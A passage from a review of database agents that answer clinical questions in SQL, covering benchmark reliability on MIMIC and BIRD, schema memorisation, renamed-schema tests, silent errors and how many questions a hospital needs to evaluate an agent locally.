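The researchers refined the skills on eight tasks, using nine tables and 1,000 patients, and then ran each task once. All eight runs gave exactly the right results, including the dates and the criteria that each patient met. The model was a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a small model can follow good local instructions. But the researchers had developed the skills on these same tasks, and they state that the test doesn't show how the system would handle new ones.

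The result is more useful as a measure of how much work such a move takes. Eight tasks required five skills and some new software, even though MIMIC-IV is a public database with unusually good documentation. At the Mayo Clinic, the data dictionary for the main records system alone lists more than 150 tables and 2,000 fields. The study doesn't report how many hours the work on MIMIC-IV took.

The researchers ran the MIMIC-IV tasks only with the skills, but they tested the agent both with and without them on 13 past requests at the Mayo Clinic. The agent chose 27% of the tables in the analysts' own code when it lacked the skills and 61% when it had them. A perfect match was unlikely, because the analysts had revised their code as doctors changed their requests.

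A larger test used artificial databases with several plausible sources for the same fact. In the three harder types of database, an agent with only the schema completed none of 144 runs correctly, even after the researchers clarified a requirement. Adding descriptions of the fields left the score at zero. With the full set of skills, the agent completed 137 runs correctly.

The same team wrote the skills and designed the databases, so some of the right choices may have been impossible to work out without the skills. But the same problem can occur in real hospitals, where a schema may show two ways to link a patient's records without showing which one the hospital's analysts trust.

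### The missing test

The most direct evidence would come from running one agent, unchanged, on private data from two or more institutions. A limited search found no such study.

FastOMOP comes closest to testing an agent on more than one private hospital database, because it ran the same agents on Lancashire's private data and on MIMIC-IV, which is not private. The EHRNavigator study used a single private hospital, as did *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), which connected GPT-4.1 to a working hospital's records. The *EHR-MCP* agent did almost perfectly on simple tasks, but it used tools that the researchers had built for that hospital, so another hospital would have to build its own versions.

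Other studies draw on many sites but give the agent only one database. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) used records of 532 newborns from 21 sites. The data were already in one table with about 1,300 variables, so the agent didn't have to deal with differences between the sites. Staff at 15 NHS practices used ClinQueryAgent, but all their data came from one regional warehouse with one set of definitions.

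Privacy rules make a test across hospitals difficult, but the hospitals wouldn't need to share any records. Each could run the same agent on its own database, with its own questions and gold queries, and publish only the scores.

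## What a benchmark score allows an institution to conclude

Suppose a hospital is considering a database agent that answered 88% of the questions correctly on a public benchmark. The case for using it rests on four premises:

1. The agent is accurate on the public database.
2. Its accuracy doesn't depend on a memorised schema.
3. The hospital's database differs from the public one only in ways that researchers have tested.
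4. Staff will notice the errors that remain.

If all four are true, the agent should do about as well at the hospital, and its mistakes should do little harm.

### What the public score measures

Strong agents score well on public data, but their overall scores depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL*, tested 22 models on CLINSQL, a set of 633 expert-annotated tasks on MIMIC-IV. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 85.5% on the easy tasks and 67.2% on the hard ones. It would score 80% overall if 70% of the tasks were easy and the rest hard, but 73% if those proportions were reversed. A hospital whose staff mostly ask hard questions should therefore expect a lower score than the benchmark's overall figure, even from an agent that copes perfectly with new schemas.

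The answer key affects a score about as much. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84.03% on BIRD's development questions with the original answers, but 77.25% when Memon and colleagues marked the same responses against BIRD's 2025 corrections. Opus had seen only the original wording of the questions, which may explain part of the drop.

The software around the model can make a similar difference. On 348 BIRD questions, Opus averaged 79.5% over three runs in Anthropic's coding tool, where each agent handled up to 25 questions. It scored 86.5% through the ordinary API, with one question per conversation. A hospital that buys the same model in a different product can't assume it will get the same score. Its staff also won't supply hints like BIRD's.

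### Accuracy without the memorised names

The optimistic view is that an agent loses little accuracy on unfamiliar names if it can look them up. Opus lost no accuracy on renamed BIRD databases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only one point on opaque names when it had a lookup tool. EHR-INSPECTOR lost almost five points of F1 on renamed MIMIC-III tables, but it used an older and weaker model.

A sceptic would object that these tests all used public databases. Renaming removes the familiar names but leaves the stored data, which Khoeurn and colleagues warn may also be familiar to a model. It also doesn't remove anything the model remembers about how a benchmark's authors interpreted their questions. An agent querying a hospital's private data has none of this help.

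A renamed copy can also hide a loss by making the schema clearer. Qiao and colleagues renamed MIMIC-IV to reduce reliance on memory, but they note that their descriptive names and consistent identifiers also clarify the links between records. If an agent loses four points because it can't use its memory and gains four from clearer names, its score stays the same.

Several of the names in that copy, including `hospitaladmissions` and `diagnosiscodes`, already appeared in the list of renamings that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, so a model trained since then could have memorised the renamed schema too.

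### What a renamed copy leaves unchanged

A renamed copy of a database keeps the tables' structure, the stored values and the conventions used to record them. If accuracy falls on a well-made copy, the new names caused the drop. If accuracy doesn't fall, the agent can cope with those names, but the result doesn't show how well it would handle a database with a different design.

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, tested the effect of database structure. They put the same invented data about a social media service into ten databases, each with a different arrangement of tables. Four models then wrote queries for the same 15 questions on each database. Since the data never changed, a model should have got the same answer to a given question on every database. For an average pair of databases, Gemini 3's answers agreed on 81.6% of the questions, Claude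 Sonnet 4.6's on 67.8%, ChatGPT 5's on 43.6% and DeepSeek's on 33.9%.

Many of the disagreements were silent errors. One question was how many clips users had made from each live stream. In one database, live streams shared a table with other live content, and a column gave each row's type. Claude left out the filter on that column, so its result had about 2,000 extra rows. Similarly, if a hospital keeps inpatient stays and outpatient visits in one table, an agent used to a table of only inpatient stays may count both.

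These figures probably overstate the problem for a database agent. The models had only the table definitions and no tools, so they couldn't check the values in the type column. Some questions were also ambiguous, and agreement was higher (88.7% for Gemini and 82.2% for Claude) on a second dataset with clearer questions and newer models. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer on every database.

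Local names and values are also less tidy than those in most benchmarks. *SQLMorph* (2026) classifies roughly 80% of the table and column names in BIRD's development set as natural language, whereas company databases often use abbreviations and specialist terms. *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026) includes a test called RealEHR, built on a private clinical data warehouse. Renaming MIMIC's columns would not reproduce the language in RealEHR, because the same concept can appear there as a trade name, a generic name, a Korean translation, a hospital code or an abbreviation, and the questions use the shorthand of doctors reviewing charts.

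The hospital's database therefore probably differs in untested ways. Agents with tools have done well on some private data, as FastOMOP did in Lancashire, but that database followed a public data model and the questions were precise.

### Whether staff would notice the errors

Clinicians and analysts know their own wards, so they will question an answer of zero emergency admissions, but they are much less likely to question a count that is 8% too low. *FD-NL2SQL* (2026), a study of questions about cancer trials, traces such silent errors to guessed columns, joins and values. Memon and colleagues warn that users who can't read SQL may be given confident wrong answers.

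Software can flag some of the doubtful answers. On the databases published after Opus's training, LuthorSQL's small model was right on 96.1% of the questions it was confident enough to answer itself, far above its score on the full set. Its confidence was therefore a useful signal, but about four of the roughly 100 answers it kept were wrong and were not flagged.

A simpler check is to ask the agent the same question several times. In Khoeurn and colleagues' test, 30% of the questions had mixed results over three runs. Conflicting answers would be a reason for caution. But an agent that misunderstands a table the same way every time, for example by always counting ordered drugs as administered ones, will give answers that agree and so pass the check.

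### A test the hospital can run

The hospital can test the premises itself, using the public database to measure the role of memory and its own database to measure everything else.

The hospital should begin by asking the model the benchmark's questions without the schema, as Memon and colleagues did with Opus, to see whether memorization may have contributed to the public score. If the hospital's record system comes from a vendor, staff should also ask the model to list that system's tables, because the vendor's manuals may be public.

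Next, the hospital makes a copy of the public database in which every table and column has exactly one new name. The new names should be unpublished, about as clear as the old ones, and chosen by someone other than the tested model. A key that had the same name in several tables should also have the same new name in each. For example, MIMIC-III calls its diagnosis code `ICD9_CODE` both in the table of patients' diagnoses and in the table that explains the codes. The list of new names in *Towards Error-Free EHRs* has `ICD_CODE` for one table and `ICD9CODE` for the other, so the agent loses a clue about how to join the tables.

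For this test, real tables are safer than the views that Wang and colleagues use, because an agent that prints a view's stored definition will see the old names.

The hospital should then check that the copy has the same rows and the same contents, because a row count alone can miss errors in the data. For example, *EHRCon* (2024) reports that drug start times were later than end times in a version of MIMIC-III converted to the OMOP data model, so the two columns had to be swapped.

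The gold queries need the new names too. A program called a SQL parser should make the changes, because it can tell which table each column belongs to. For example, the `code` column in a table of billing codes becomes `billingcode` in Qiao and colleagues' copy, and a simple search-and-replace would also turn `icd_code` into `icd_billingcode`. The hospital should run each gold query before and after the change, and drop or repair any whose results differ.

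When a schema is renamed, everything else that mentions a name has to be updated to match, including key definitions, prompts, tool descriptions and documentation. Old instructions can remain even in a careful study. Khoeurn and colleagues moved some of their databases' semantic layers from Snowflake to BigQuery, and later found that about 230 of 3,022 descriptions still contained advice meant for Snowflake. If such leftovers exist only in the renamed version, their effect on the score will look like an effect of the new names.

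The agent then answers the same questions on both versions, at least three times each. The model, tools, prompts and wording of the questions should stay the same, and the runs should alternate between versions in case the provider updates the model. Staff should read a sample of the failures before blaming the schema. In one of Khoeurn and colleagues' experiments, a model often left out the final bracket of a long tool call, which reversed the ranking of the tools until the researchers fixed the software that read the calls.

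Finally, the hospital tests the agent on its own database. The questions should be real staff requests in their original wording, including some that the data can't answer. Two people who know the data should write each gold query separately, then settle any differences. If they disagree about what a question means, the agent will probably have trouble with it too.

Some of these questions should stay unused until the agent is final. Memon and colleagues tried about eleven ways of combining judges to pick the best query. The best combination gained 2.01 points on the questions they used to choose it but only 0.29 on questions they had held back.

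### How many questions the test needs

The comparison of the two versions is a paired test, because the agent answers every question under both sets of names. Only the questions it gets right on one version and wrong on the other provide evidence of a difference. Let $p$ be the share of such questions and $d$ the drop in accuracy that the hospital wants to be able to detect. The number of questions needed is about

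$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of size $d$. Medical researchers use the same formula when they compare two tests on the same patients. For example, *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used it to plan a study of cancer patients in Nairobi.

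A reasonable value for $p$ is 0.20, because about a fifth of the questions changed between right and wrong when Khoeurn and colleagues ran the same agent twice on the same names. To detect a drop of five points, $d$ is 0.05:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 \times 0.4472 + 0.84 \times 0.4444)^2}{0.0025} = \frac{1.562}{0.0025} \approx 625$$

With 625 questions, a typical result would be 78 that the agent got right only with the original names and 47 that it got right only with the new ones. The other 500 would have the same outcome on both. The required number depends heavily on the size of the drop:

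| Drop to detect | Questions needed if 10% differ | Questions needed if 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 |
| 10 points | 75 | 155 |

The choice of statistical test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the standard and mid-p versions of the test need almost the same number of pairs, while the exact conditional version is less sensitive.

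The formula assumes one run on each version. Averaging three runs on each removes much of the random variation, so the hospital needs fewer questions. It would need about 210 if all of the 20% disagreement were random and the new names made every question slightly harder. It would need about 300 if the names made 5% of the questions impossible and only the remaining disagreement were random.

Most of the published tests are smaller than this:

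| Test | Size | Same questions under old and new names? |
|---|---|---|
| Khoeurn and colleagues, opaque names | 135 questions | Yes |
| Memon and colleagues, renamed BIRD databases | 177 questions | Yes |
| *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, renamed MIMIC-III | 22 notes | Yes |
| FastOMOP in Lancashire | 266 questions | No |
| EHRNavigator at Yale | 100 questions | No |
| RealEHR | 47 questions | No |
| CLINSQL | 633 tasks | No |

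If 20% of the outcomes differ, a single run on 177 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop is about nine points or more. Khoeurn and colleagues ran their 135 questions three times, which provides more information than a single run would, and the loss they found without a lookup was far too large to be chance. The 22 notes probably contain about 1,700 items, but items from one note share a patient and often a table, so they provide less evidence than 1,700 separate questions would. CLINSQL is just large enough for the hospital's comparison, and its tasks already have expert annotations.

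Memon and colleagues put the cost of Opus at about two cents per question, so running the agent on 625 questions, three times each on two versions, would cost about $75, although a larger database would probably cost more. Writing the questions would be more expensive. If staff needed half an hour to write and check each one, 625 would take about eight weeks of full-time work, which is a good reason to use existing questions for the comparison on the public database.

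The local test can be smaller because it estimates one accuracy rate rather than a small difference between two. If the agent answers 85% of 200 local questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points. With 47 questions, it is about ten. The hospital should also look at which questions the agent got wrong, because one wrong drug count may matter more than several wrong staffing figures.

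### Giving local tables MIMIC's names

If models remember MIMIC so well, a hospital could try to use that memory by showing the agent the hospital's own tables under MIMIC's names. A limited search found no study of this idea, so the arguments here rest on reasoning alone.

The hospital could do this with views and leave its tables unchanged:

```sql
CREATE VIEW admissions AS
SELECT patient_no  AS subject_id,
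       visit_no    AS hadm_id,
       source_code AS admission_location
FROM encounters;
```

If a local database used MIMIC's names and table structure, the model would already know the names and how to join the tables, so it might need fewer lookups. It could also reuse patterns from the many MIMIC queries in its training data. EHR-INSPECTOR found fewer items in MIMIC-III after the familiar names were removed, so familiar names might help an agent find more in a local database.

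The model might also apply what it remembers about MIMIC's data. In MIMIC-IV, each row of `admissions` is a hospital stay. If the local `encounters` table also holds outpatient visits, a remembered query that counts rows will count far too many stays. A filter for `EMERGENCY ROOM` will match no rows if the hospital writes `ED`. MIMIC-III obscures the ages of patients over 89, so a model might exclude or recode patients that old in the local data too, and drop the hospital's real 95-year-olds from a count.

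Many of these remembered queries would fail with an error message under the hospital's own names. With the view, they run without an error message even though they are still wrong.

Staff could correct the view by leaving out the outpatient visits and translating `ED` into `EMERGENCY ROOM`. But they would have to make similar corrections to every table, which would mean converting the whole database to MIMIC's format. If a hospital is willing to do that much work, OMOP is a better target, because its designers intended it for many hospitals and it comes with standard codes.

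The closest evidence comes from the EGRefine study, where untested column names lowered accuracy on BIRD as well. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points across all three text-to-SQL systems.

Clear names that describe the local data seem safer than names borrowed from MIMIC. An agent can tell from the name `all_patient_visits` that outpatients may be included, while `admissions` suggests that they aren't. A hospital that still wants to try MIMIC's names can run its local questions under both sets of names and count the wrong answers returned without an error message. If MIMIC's names raise accuracy but also produce more of these wrong answers, the hospital may be better off keeping its local names despite the lower score.
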